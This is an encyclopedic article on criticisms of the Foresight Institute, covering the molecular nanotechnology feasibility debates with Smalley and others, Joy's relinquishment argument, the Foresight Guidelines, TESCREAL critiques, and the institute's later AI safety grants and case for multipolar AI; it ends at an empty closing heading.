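# Criticisms of the Foresight Institute and its replies, from nanotechnology to decentralized AI

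## What the Foresight Institute is and what it has argued

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in California. Eric Drexler, an engineer, and Christine Peterson, a writer and lecturer on technology, founded it in 1986 to prepare society for molecular nanotechnology, which means building products with machines the size of molecules. Today it gives grants and prizes and runs conferences and fellowships on subjects from longevity to brain-computer interfaces. Its largest programme is on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and its chief executive has argued for a future in which many AI systems and institutions share power.

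Criticisms of Drexler, the Foresight Institute and the loose movement of technologists around them are easily confused because the three share so much history, but the differences matter. The institute names Drexler as a co-founder but not among its current staff or board, and he went on to study AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Foresight has also changed its main subject, and some of the objections concern a technical idea or a political outlook rather than an organisation.

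According to MIT Technology Review, the founders, who were then married and both had MIT degrees, moved from the Northeast to Palo Alto to start the institute. Their stated goal was to organise discussion of nanotechnology's technical and social implications. They took for granted that the technology would arrive and bring rapid change.

### What Drexler proposed

Molecular manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology, means building products by using molecular machines to place reactive molecules exactly where the designer wants them. Drexler presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which has a foreword by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. His second major book on the subject, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT and gave engineers calculations of how molecular gears and bearings would move, how heat would disturb them, and how often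 they would make errors. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, the online text of a chapter from a popular book, compares molecular manufacturing to an automated factory full of conveyor belts, rollers and swinging robot arms. In molecular manufacturing, the moving parts would be molecules.

The central machine in *Engines of Creation* is the assembler, a proposed molecular device that would build structures by mechanically guiding chemical reactions, a process called mechanosynthesis. An arm would take a small reactive molecule from a supply and carry it to a chosen site on the workpiece, keeping it away from anything else it might react with. The arm would press the molecule against the site until a bond formed, then let go and return for the next one, with a program setting the order of the moves. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, so the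 result depends on which reactions are chemically favoured. An assembler would control which molecules meet and where. It could also use physical force to drive reactions that would not otherwise go ahead, as Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

Placement has to be very precise. In 1989 Drexler outlined an assembler whose positions would vary by a standard deviation of less than 0.04 nanometres, according to Foresight Institute's *1989*, a history of its first conference. That is about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. One obstacle is heat, which keeps every molecule in motion. If the assembler's arm behaves like a spring of stiffness s, its typical thermal displacement at temperature T is σ = √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a σ of 0.04 nanometres requires a stiffness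 of about 2.6 newtons per metre.

In some versions the assembler could also build copies of itself, and much of its economic promise depended on this. Drexler imagined a replicator that takes a thousand seconds to copy itself. If every copy does the same, one replicator becomes about 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. The first machine might be very expensive, but later ones would cost little more than their raw materials and energy.

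Popular accounts of what assemblers could make often went further than Drexler did. MIT Technology Review described machines that would make any material the laws of nature permit, and said Drexler expected them within a few decades. Drexler had written that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Freitas and Merkle add that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading. A long dispute with chemists developed over whether even the more modest machine is possible.

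### The dangers, and the active shield

Drexler also feared that a replicator might escape control, feed on ordinary materials and multiply faster than anyone could respond. *Engines of Creation* called this accident "gray goo". He feared deliberate use too, by a state that could build weapons in enormous numbers or that no longer needed the people it ruled. He did not think a ban would work, because somebody else would continue the research. He wanted cooperating democracies to develop the technology first and then proceed carefully.

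He proposed an active shield for the world after that breakthrough, a standing defence that would watch for dangerous technology and counter it. He compared it to white blood cells rather than a fixed wall. Tiny defensive machines would patrol, recognise a dangerous replicator and destroy it before it spread. But whoever controlled a system that could find and destroy machines anywhere would have formidable power. In Foresight's later version of the idea, many parties run the shield and watch each other.

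Foresight's first conference had the same mixture of promotion and warning, so whatever critics mean by "overselling", Foresight was not silent about the risks. The conference brought 150 invited participants to Palo Alto on 27–29 October 1989, after the Loma Prieta earthquake forced it to move from its planned venue at Stanford. Drexler opened by saying that the United States "must join in or risk being left behind". Tracy Handel of the chemical company DuPont presented a protein designed from scratch, and John Foster of IBM showed how to pin single molecules to a surface. Merkle also spoke on the control of self-replicating systems, Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology well, and Arthur Kantrowitz argued for keeping the research open rather than classified.

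### From nanotechnology to AI

AI was on Foresight's agenda from the beginning. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, and the institute's *40 Years of Foresight* lists machine intelligence among the subjects the founding group took up in 1986. But for many years nanotechnology came first. Foresight held further conferences on it and awarded the Feynman Prizes, named after the physicist Richard Feynman. Two winners, David Baker and Fraser Stoddart, later received Nobel Prizes in chemistry.

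Foresight was also interested in computer security, which mattered for its later work on AI. In the late 1990s it held weekly meetings on the subject at its office in Los Altos, and it says the phrase "open source", now the usual name for software whose code anyone may read and reuse, came from one of them.

The Foresight Institute's January 2010 conference, titled "the Synergy of Molecular Manufacturing and AGI", combined the institute's older subject, molecular manufacturing, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, describes a series of annual strategy meetings on AGI that followed later in the decade. In 2017 the participants drafted policies for different dates at which AGI might arrive. In 2018 they discussed coordination between the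 parties developing it, especially in the United States and China, and recommended starting with concrete, low-stakes issues.

At the third meeting, in San Francisco on 20 June 2019, participants looked for ways to recast rivalry as cooperation. They included people from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI and from the Future of Humanity Institute. One session covered "intelligent voluntary cooperation" and another covered policy for a decentralised take-off, in which AI advances in many places at once.

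The first of those sessions drew on a book then in preparation, *Gaming the Future* (2022), by Peterson, Allison Duettmann of Foresight and Mark Miller, chief scientist of the smart-contract company Agoric. Foresight summarises the book as an answer to three questions: how civilisation can cooperate better, how it can defend itself better, and how it can do both in light of AI. Its guiding principle is voluntary cooperation, meaning that parties should interact only by consent, so that each expects to gain. The authors want to extend to AI systems the institutions and security methods that let people deal with strangers.

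Duettmann also founded the website behind Existential Hope, a Foresight programme whose name inverts "existential risk". The programme develops positive pictures of the future that might guide technology. In a July grant notice, *Foresight Institute* (2026), the Future of Life Institute recommended $485,000 to expand the programme and bring in people from more parts of the world.

### Who runs it and who pays

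Duettmann is now chief executive. Karolina Eklöw is chief operating officer, and Beatrice Erkers, who previously held that post, directs Existential Hope. Peterson sits on the board with James Bennett, another member from the founding years. The board also includes Dean Tribble of Agoric, Brandon Goldman of the investment firm Lionheart Ventures and Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital.

Foresight has been a smaller organization than readers of its critics might assume. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, it took in $173,000 in 2015 and about $500,000 in 2020. Its revenue then grew to $9.36 million in 2024, when it spent $3.75 million.

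Foresight spent $1.52 million on its AI safety programme in 2024, two-fifths of all its spending, according to its *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026). Donors gave $4.5 million in cryptocurrency that year, nearly all of it reserved for AI safety and for an endowment. At the end of the year Foresight held $2 million for an endowment in whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's workings in a computer.

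The announced size of the grants programme has changed. In a 2025 call for proposals on AI safety, the Foresight Institute planned to continue giving about $5 million a year. By June 2026, its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* put the figure at around $3 million, for a programme that covered longevity and nanotechnology as well as safety. The current call, with an application deadline of 31 October 2026, gives no yearly total. The latest stated figure is therefore about $3 million, which is an announced sum, not an audited one.

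The June programme had seven focus areas: security, private AI, decentralised and cooperative AI, science and forecasting, neurotechnology, longevity, and molecular nanotechnology. Foresight has since regrouped its priorities, and the current version of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* has three calls. One is for computing hardware that individuals or communities own and control. Another covers coordination between people and AI systems, along with insurance and independent assessment of AI risk. The third funds AI-driven research in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. A typical grant is $30,000 to $100,000. Recipients must now release their code, data and results openly, which Foresight previously preferred but did not require. Past recipients include well-known figures in AI safety such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave of FAR AI.

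Grantees can also use computers and offices at two hubs, in San Francisco and Berlin, and a partner organisation runs a third site in Cape Town. Foresight announced the hubs for its fortieth anniversary. In the announcement, *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, it said it wanted AI to speed up science "without locking in centralized power structures or risking existential safety". The funders it named in June were Protocol Labs, which develops decentralised network software; the venture firm Gigafund; and Arrison's 100 Plus Capital, alongside private donors.

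### One power or many

The worry about centralised power rests on a distinction that Duettmann draws in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025) between unipolar and multipolar scenarios. In a unipolar scenario, one AI system, or one body controlling it, holds decisive power over the world. Writers on AI also call such a power a singleton. An example is a global authority that owns the only superintelligent system and uses it to watch everyone and stop any rival. In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems, people and institutions hold power and none can dominate the rest. For example, companies, governments and private citizens might each have their own AI agents and deal with one another under shared rules. Some scenarios fall between the two, such as a few governments each running a national AI project.

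Duettmann defends the multipolar side more cautiously than the title suggests. She lists serious dangers in a multipolar world, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons, and says she is not trying to prove that such a world is better or more likely. She thinks it may be the lesser evil, and that researchers have given it too little attention compared with plans that put one project in charge. The grants are meant to help correct that imbalance.

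Critics have made three main complaints. The oldest is that Drexler and Foresight overstated what molecular nanotechnology could do and how soon it would come. Another is that their general outlook is too optimistic about technology and too libertarian in its politics. The most recent is that decentralised AI, to which Foresight now gives much of its money, is not a safe path.

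## The charge that it oversold molecular nanotechnology

People who accuse Drexler or Foresight of overselling nanotechnology may mean that assemblers cannot work, that they were never as close as enthusiasts said, or that promoting an unbuilt technology to the public was a bad way to start a scientific field. These claims are separate, since assemblers could be possible but decades away, and poor publicity is not evidence about whether they can work. But critics and defenders have confused the three from the start. In an early exchange, Whole Earth Review (1990) published a critique of "the Cult of Nanotechnology" by the writer Simson Garfinkel, along with a rebuttal by Drexler.

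### The quarrel with *Scientific American*

Stix (1996) made a much more public attack in *Waiting for Breakthroughs*, a six-page *Scientific American* news story about a Foresight conference and its attendees. The subheading called them "nanoists" and described their hope of global abundance as a "prophecy" that working researchers had challenged. Readers who wrote in to complain said Stix had compared the conference-goers to acolytes and Drexler to the cartoon character Mr. Peabody. Stix ended with "cargo cult science", Richard Feynman's phrase for work that copies the forms of science without its substance. The phrase stung because the nanotechnologists traced their idea to a 1959 talk by Feynman and had named their prize after him.

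The main chronology of what followed is the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, which is openly partisan. On 19 March 1996 Foresight published a full rebuttal on the web by Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre. On 5 April the magazine demanded that Foresight stop quoting the story online and said that the "proper way" to comment was a letter to the editor. Foresight replied that the quotations were fair use. John Rennie, the editor-in-chief, answered the rebuttal on 10 May. According to Foresight, he gave no technical support for his doubts but said he could get some if he tried. Foresight posted his letter with its own rebuttal.

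In late May the magazine put up a web page with links to nanotechnology work at Caltech, IBM and the Naval Research Laboratory. Foresight says that this "amounts to a correction", but the magazine does not seem to have thought so. In August it printed four letters, three of them critical of Stix, and the editors replied that readers of Foresight's critique would find "little in the way of specific cited errors", a remark that Foresight itself records. The article's page on the magazine's website has no correction notice. The magazine's tone later softened. On its website in April 1997, it praised NASA simulations of gears built from carbon nanotubes and called such parts "certainly plausible".

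Carl Feynman, a computer scientist and Richard Feynman's son, wrote one of the printed letters. He argued that calling nanotechnology a cargo cult because its proponents analysed devices nobody had built was as absurd as calling astronautics one before Sputnik. This is a fair answer to ridicule, but it does not show that assemblers would work, since engineers have analysed plenty of machines that never worked.

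Some of the unprinted letters were more nuanced than the main dispute. David Forrest, a materials engineer, said there was little doubt that complex assembler systems needed more than a decade of further work, but that this was a separate question from whether they were possible or desirable. David Naegle of the computer company Silicon Graphics noted that Drexler himself had worried about a "bogosity factor", meaning people who treat a promising field as a cure for everything and make wild claims about it. At least some of Foresight's defenders therefore accepted that there was hype, but attributed it to followers.

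### A vision that would not change

By the end of the 1990s, the complaint had shifted from hype to stubbornness. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) described "one pointed criticism" of Foresight, that Drexler refused to revise his picture of a miniature robotic world while scientists were learning more about how matter behaves at that scale. The reporter had heard him tell Foresight's conference in November 1998 that "there is no controversy" over who was right. Drexler said he had asked for technical criticisms and found none that stood up.

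George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist and a pioneer of molecular self-assembly, said that enthusiasm for most of these ideas had not grown since the beginning and was, "if anything, less" as real expertise in building small things increased. He still gave Drexler credit for trying to imagine such a world. Merkle replied that self-replicating assemblers with robotic arms remained the most likely route. He said computer scientists were comfortable with the idea because "you can do it on a computer", but chemists and physicists would take time to convince. His reply left open the chemists' doubt about whether molecules would behave in a laboratory as they did in the designs.

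The charge of stubbornness is only partly right. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of molecular manufacturing, published a paper that favoured desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves, as the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* notes. This change made the gray goo accident much less relevant to Drexler's proposal. But the new design still depended on mechanically guided reactions, the step Whitesides and his colleagues did not believe in.

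### Smalley and Drexler on the chemistry

Among chemists, Richard Smalley of Rice University pressed this point hardest. He had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he asked how soon the world would see Drexler's tiny robots. The article's subheading read, "The simple answer is never."

Smalley's first objection, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that an assembler would need several manipulating "fingers" to control a reaction, and there would be no room for them all. The assembler would have to manage the atoms around the reaction site as well as the one it was adding, and the fingers are themselves made of atoms. His second objection, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and then fail to come off where the designer wanted it.

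Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003, which Foresight also sent to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He said that Smalley had attacked a straw man, because his own proposal had always been to position reactive molecules, whose atoms hold together without help. Enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells) and ribosomes (which build proteins) work without fingers, and he argued that an assembler would not need them either.

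*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced this letter and three more to the readers of *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme. But enzymes work in water, he wrote, and so cannot build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make a vast range of products, but not crystals of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He argued that a water-based assembler could not make most of what modern industry relies on, and that a dry one would require a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

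Drexler then said that his factories would contain no enzymes. He argued that controlling where molecules met would prevent most side reactions, and that chemical groups next to the reaction site could serve some of the functions that water serves around an enzyme. He expected well-chosen reactants to allow millions of reliable steps a second. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or choose a different target.

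Smalley's last letter has the better version of his argument. He agreed that a robot arm pressing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. All the atoms near the site move as the bonds form, and together they must follow one particular path among many. A simple push along a few directions does not control that. Smalley suspected that an arm could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions. He finished angrily, telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

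Smalley's claim that enzymes need water was too strong. Shortly afterwards, the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cited research from 1984 showing that many enzymes also work in organic solvents without water, and noted that a few act on vapours with no liquid at all. This gives Drexler little support, however, because an enzyme's ability to do its usual job in a different solvent does not show that it can build diamond.

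The list of workable reactions mattered more, and neither man had the evidence he needed about it. Smalley never showed that the list was short. He also wrote that by failing to supply a working strategy, Drexler had "implicitly" agreed that the idea could not work, which does not follow. Foresight could point to quantum-mechanical calculations by Merkle and a colleague of one step in building diamond. In that step, a tool carries a reactive carbon atom to a pair of atoms on the surface, bonds it there, twists by 90 degrees to break one of its own bonds to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. A chemist can check a proposal this specific, but a calculation for one step cannot show how often a real tool would fail over billions of steps, or who could build the tool.

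Foresight wrote as though the question were settled. It said that molecular manufacturing needed hard work "but not scientific breakthroughs", that other scientists' objections "were answered long ago", and that the idea of scientific evidence against it was "a chemists' urban legend". These statements justify the charge that the institute itself oversold the technology. Nobody had built the central device or tested most of its parts, and the claim that no breakthroughs were needed went well beyond what calculations could support.

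By Merkle's count, reported in the Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, five of the eight letters that the magazine later printed about the exchange supported molecular manufacturing, one opposed it and two were sceptical. Richard Jones, a British physicist, challenged a different point, the argument that because cells are full of working molecular machines, Drexler's rigid ones must be possible too. In Amor Mundi's *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009), he describes his book *Soft Machines* as in essence a refutation of that argument. On his blog, also called Soft Machines, he complains that Drexler's supporters respond to each failed design by proposing another, and that every design they discard takes them further from a machine that can make anything chemistry allows. In the same post he praises Robert Freitas and Merkle for making proposals detailed enough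 to criticise.

### The study Congress did not order

Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review, and Christine Peterson had called for one before a House committee that April. This counts in Foresight's favour, since people who knowingly oversell a technology do not usually ask for an independent review of it. An earlier version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill required a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and research agenda if possible, but the final text required a study only of "molecular self-assembly".

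The change of wording removed most of the study's purpose, because chemists had been doing self-assembly for years. In self-assembly, molecules drift into a stable arrangement on their own, as water does when it forms ice. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society whose account strongly favours Drexler, says that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The group's president publicly mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had done it. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the Smalley debate as part of a wider contest over whose research counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for it, with funding and legislation at stake. The change to the study fits that reading well.

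The National Research Council's review committee held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to go beyond its instructions and consider molecular manufacturing, meaning systems that could build complex products with molecular precision. *Molecular Self-Assembly*, a chapter of the review *A Matter of Size* (2006), presents the committee's findings.

The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices. Errors limit it, because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If each joining step goes wrong with probability ε and a product needs n steps, the share of perfect products is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nε). With one error per million steps, a product that needs a million steps comes out right about 37% of the time, and one that needs ten million steps comes out right about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex manufacturing therefore needs ways of preventing errors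 or removing them, and living cells have several.

The committee was careful about Drexler's more ambitious scheme. It said the machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. The arguments that they could achieve this used accepted science, but experimenters had not yet demonstrated many of the key concepts. The committee described the work in *Nanosystems*' own words, as a "theoretical analysis demonstrating the possibility of a class of as-yet unrealizable devices". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to current studies of space elevators. Rockets were later built but space elevators have not been, so the comparison does not strongly support either side.

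The National Academies report concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that molecular manufacturing systems could eventually reach. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. Foresight announced the report under the headline "National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing". The headline is defensible but more optimistic than the chapter, which also said that the theoretical arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. The report is still the best outside judgement in this dispute, and it supports neither Smalley's claim that molecular manufacturing would never work nor Foresight's claim that the science was settled.

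### Whether the publicity backfired

Even if Drexler was right about the physics, he and Foresight may have harmed their own cause. Luke Muehlhauser makes this case about advocates of molecular nanotechnology in general in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a 2017 study for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation that wanted lessons for building young fields. He argues that the advocates aimed at a popular audience before they had done much technical work. This irritated chemists, who saw an unproven idea getting more attention than their own research. Some wrongly suspected that the attention had also brought in a lot of money. The advocates were dismissive of mainstream chemistry as well. Chemists responded by shutting them out, and the field lost the people and funders it most needed.

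Foresight described sceptical chemists as an "old guard" who felt "confused and threatened". *Cargo Cult Science*, a blog post by Harper, describes a business forum in Spain that came to a halt when academics berated a speaker for showing a picture of a desktop nanofactory. "It's just irresponsible," said one. At dinner afterwards, some of the scientists compared Foresight to a cult.

Muehlhauser is right to make this argument cautiously. He calls his account rough impressions and allows that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth. His detailed examples of scientists excluding a rival group come from cryonics, the freezing of people after death, which he discusses alongside nanotechnology. The order of events is also less clear-cut than he suggests, since Drexler published a technical paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years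 before *Engines of Creation*. But one paper is a thin foundation for a field, and the full engineering analysis did not appear until 1992.

The publicity won recruits. Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology", and he praised Foresight's contributions in the same letter. Drexler and Foresight helped to make nanotechnology famous, but the chemists and materials scientists who took over the word left out his version. The New Atlantis argued that Congress would never have voted billions for nanotechnology without Drexler's vision, but by Foresight's own reckoning the federal nanotechnology programme gave nothing directly to molecular manufacturing.

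### The forecast after forty years

Drexler's forecast of a few decades dates from 1986, which puts the deadline at 2016 if he meant three decades and 2036 if he meant five. Some of his allies predicted faster progress. In *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole*, an undated article hosted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Merkle says that with the right decisions there could be real results in "maybe twenty years' time". He was then at Xerox, where he still worked in early 1999, so his twenty years were up by about 2019. Jim Von Ehr, a software executive who had helped to endow the Feynman Prize, told *Scientific American* in 1996 that the magazine's sneers would make amusing reading in 25 years, which would be 2021, after the nanotechnology revolution.

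No one has built an assembler. Merkle's defenders can say that the right decisions were never made, and the lack of federal money makes that hard to refute. But private investors backed Zyvex, a company that in 1999 intended to build Drexler's assembler and has not produced one.

Scientists have learned to place single atoms and molecules, which is a much smaller achievement than building an assembler. By the time of the 2006 review, experimenters had used the fine tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Others had coated silicon with hydrogen, removed chosen hydrogen atoms with such a tip, and used the gaps to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in the crystal. These experiments show that precise placement is possible, but they were slow and very difficult, and the silicon work needed an almost perfectly flat surface. An assembler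 would have to build in three dimensions, with strong bonds, at enormous speed and with hardly any mistakes.

The National Research Council made a rough projection for industry. Chip factories in 2006 were making features 90 nanometres wide. If they kept halving that width every five years, eight halvings would bring it to about a third of a nanometre, roughly the size of an atom, by the mid-2040s. The committee did not promise that the trend would last, and the projection covered only patterns on a surface.

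Researchers have achieved more by working with molecules in solution, where chemists already knew how to make things. Open Philanthropy calls this the "soft" route. One example is DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into a planned shape. Richard Jones and Eric Drexler both consider the soft route more promising than moving atoms with a microscope tip. Drexler had told Smalley in 2003 that self-assembly was the place to start, and would lead by stages to machines with more and more control. The early stages have gone well, and David Baker won his share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. The later stages, in which such molecules would become the tools of a general-purpose factory, remain a proposal.

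## The charges of techno-optimism and libertarian politics

Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children with a machine that could not work, but Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared the machine because he thought it would work. Joy had spoken at Foresight's first conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation* and this time found some of Drexler's safeguards naive.

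### Joy's case for giving technologies up

In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons are not. An engineered germ or a replicator can copy itself, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. Building a bomb also takes rare materials and closely guarded knowledge, while a small group might make a germ or replicator from ordinary supplies once the knowledge is public. Companies were developing these technologies commercially, and Joy saw no profit for anyone in publicising the dangers.

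Joy thought Drexler's active shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the living world it was meant to protect, as the immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. He also doubted that anyone could build such shields in time, and expected the work on them to have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. He saw relinquishment as the only alternative, by which he meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by international conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and giving up some privacy and commercial secrecy.

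Joy mentioned Foresight only in passing. He criticized Drexler's safeguards and the leading advocates of the new technologies in general, many of whom he thought had too little humility and common sense. But he shared their forecast, expecting the breakthrough to assemblers "within the next 20 years", a period that ended in 2020. In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. On timing, the comparison fits both Joy and Foresight, but Joy's question about what to do if such machines arrive does not depend on the date.

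### The Foresight Guidelines

Foresight had begun its answer before Joy published. In February 1999 it held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow. Drexler, Merkle, Miller, Peterson and others drafted safety rules for developers, and they were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when the *Wired* article came out. Foresight invited Joy to discuss it in May 2000. According to the sixth version of the rules, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance.

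The Foresight Institute wrote the 2004 version as scorecards, on which professionals, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5 for each rule. Under these rules, molecular manufacturing systems should contain no self-replicating machines. Any replicator built under approved and controlled conditions should need something that nature does not supply, such as an exotic fuel or instructions sent from outside, so that it cannot copy itself if it escapes. It should also be unable to evolve. Because evolution needs copying errors that occasionally produce a working variant, designers would encode the machine's instructions so that any error scrambles them completely. Governments should restrict replicating technology to responsible parties where they can, prosecute misuse where appropriate, and see that developers who certify compliance get cheaper insurance.

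Foresight wanted researchers to adopt their own controls before outsiders imposed badly informed ones. It cited as a precedent the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA, under which privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their experiments for review. This precedent is weaker than Foresight suggested, because the NIH is a government agency that funds a great deal of biology, and Foresight had no comparable power over anyone. Jacobstein admits that open talk of long-term risks and possible regulation made it difficult to get the rules accepted.

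The claims for voluntary rules also became stronger as the text was revised. In 2004 Foresight said that "soft law", meaning professional norms and good practice, might in some instances be as effective as legislation. By 2006 Jacobstein had changed this to "at least as effective". Yet he also wrote that the Guidelines should eventually become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework, possibly with surprise inspections and stiff penalties. He expected the public to want oversight by elected representatives. Foresight therefore held that voluntary rules should come first, but it left room for law.

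Its main argument against a ban was that even if 99.99% of developers obeyed, the remaining 0.01%, who would be the least responsible people in the field, could still build the technology. Jacobstein noted that the treaty on biological weapons, one of Joy's models, "was being violated on a massive scale" from the start. He conceded that nuclear controls had partly worked, but those controls depend on scarce materials, whereas nanotechnology could use carbon, which is abundant.

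This seriously weakens Joy's proposal, but the same 0.01% would ignore voluntary guidelines too. Foresight's approach is safer than a ban only if the responsible majority, left free to work, can build defences, such as the active shield, that stop the rest. Jacobstein granted Joy's point that a shield could attack what it protects, but replied that the human immune system does this too and is still worth having. He wanted several redundant layers of security. But evolution refined immune systems over millions of years, as countless animals died because their defences failed, and a shield could not be refined that way because there is only one biosphere.

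### Critics of self-regulation

The inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the Guidelines but described their limits more clearly than most opponents did. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing on nanotechnology in April 2003, he said they would probably prevent accidents but that a determined enemy could defeat every layer of protection. For example, a replicator might receive its instructions by encrypted broadcast and have too little memory to store them all, but an attacker could build one with more memory. He was reassured that defenders had kept computer viruses to a nuisance in an industry with almost no regulation. Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, objected that computer viruses stay inside computer systems, while the products of nanotechnology would enter bodies and the environment.

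Drexler was moving toward the same view. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Drexler (2004) wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology in a world of economic and strategic competition. A professional code does little about that danger, since the people who cause it will not sign the code.

Campaigners worried instead that voluntary rules serve the people who sell the technology. In a 2005 special report, the ETC Group said that wealthy countries wanted any regulation of nanotechnology to be voluntary "to keep the train speeding from lab to marketplace". The group was criticizing governments and industry there, not Foresight.

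Winner did not name Foresight either, but one of his criticisms fits it closely. He told the House hearing that promoters often call a technology "inevitable", implying that no one else has a part in the decision. He wanted panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, to hear evidence on nanotechnology and advise Congress. Peterson, who testified next on Foresight's behalf, said of molecular manufacturing, "To me, this looks inexorable." She argued that if law-abiding countries delayed, others would take the lead. She said delay would also make the work harder to monitor, because an early project would have to be large and visible, while a later one could use equipment that had by then spread everywhere.

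The argument about visibility is a good one, but "inexorable" was too strong. Peterson said in her written statement that disagreement over feasibility was blocking both the decision to pursue the goal and its funding. A technology that depends on a decision and funding is open to the kind of public choice Winner had in mind. Such determinism was not limited to Foresight. *Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004) traces the unusual forms of technological determinism in nanotechnology as a whole to the field's roots in futurism.

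### Cryonics and the wider movement

In 1999 MIT Technology Review reported that close ties with cryonics had "tainted" the Foresight Institute in the eyes of mainstream researchers. Merkle was a director of the cryonics nonprofit Alcor, whose clients hope to be revived one day, and Drexler was on its scientific advisory board. In his speech to Foresight's 1998 conference, Drexler called the absence of cryonics from American health policy a "national disgrace".

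Merkle openly acknowledged the connection. He was sure that cryonics would come about and said it was important to show people its consequences. He argued that molecular machines might one day repair the damaged tissue, so the two technologies could well converge. This answers the complaint that the subjects are unrelated, but it exposes Foresight's leaders to the better complaint that people who hope molecular machines will revive them have a personal reason to believe such machines are coming. Their forecasts therefore need careful checking, though this motive has no bearing on whether an assembler would work.

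Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have since made a much broader charge of this kind. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism", according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Most of these movements expect technology to transform humanity or give great weight to the far future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the argument that the values behind the race to build AGI descend from Anglo-American eugenics. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the pair also argue that nobody can safely build a system whose uses are undefined. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* adds that the companies pursuing AGI do not agree on what AGI is.

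Gebru and Torres attack a family of ideologies, so their charge applies to Foresight only to the extent that Foresight shares them, which it partly does. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes transhumanism as the belief that people should develop and use human enhancement technologies, including ones that extend life indefinitely. Foresight funds research on longevity and whole brain emulation. But Brennan also questions how informative the label is, and in Foresight's case it is not very informative, because an idea's origins are poor evidence of whether a particular grant is worth making. The objection to undefined systems is more substantial, but it applies first to the companies building AGI.

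### The case for hope

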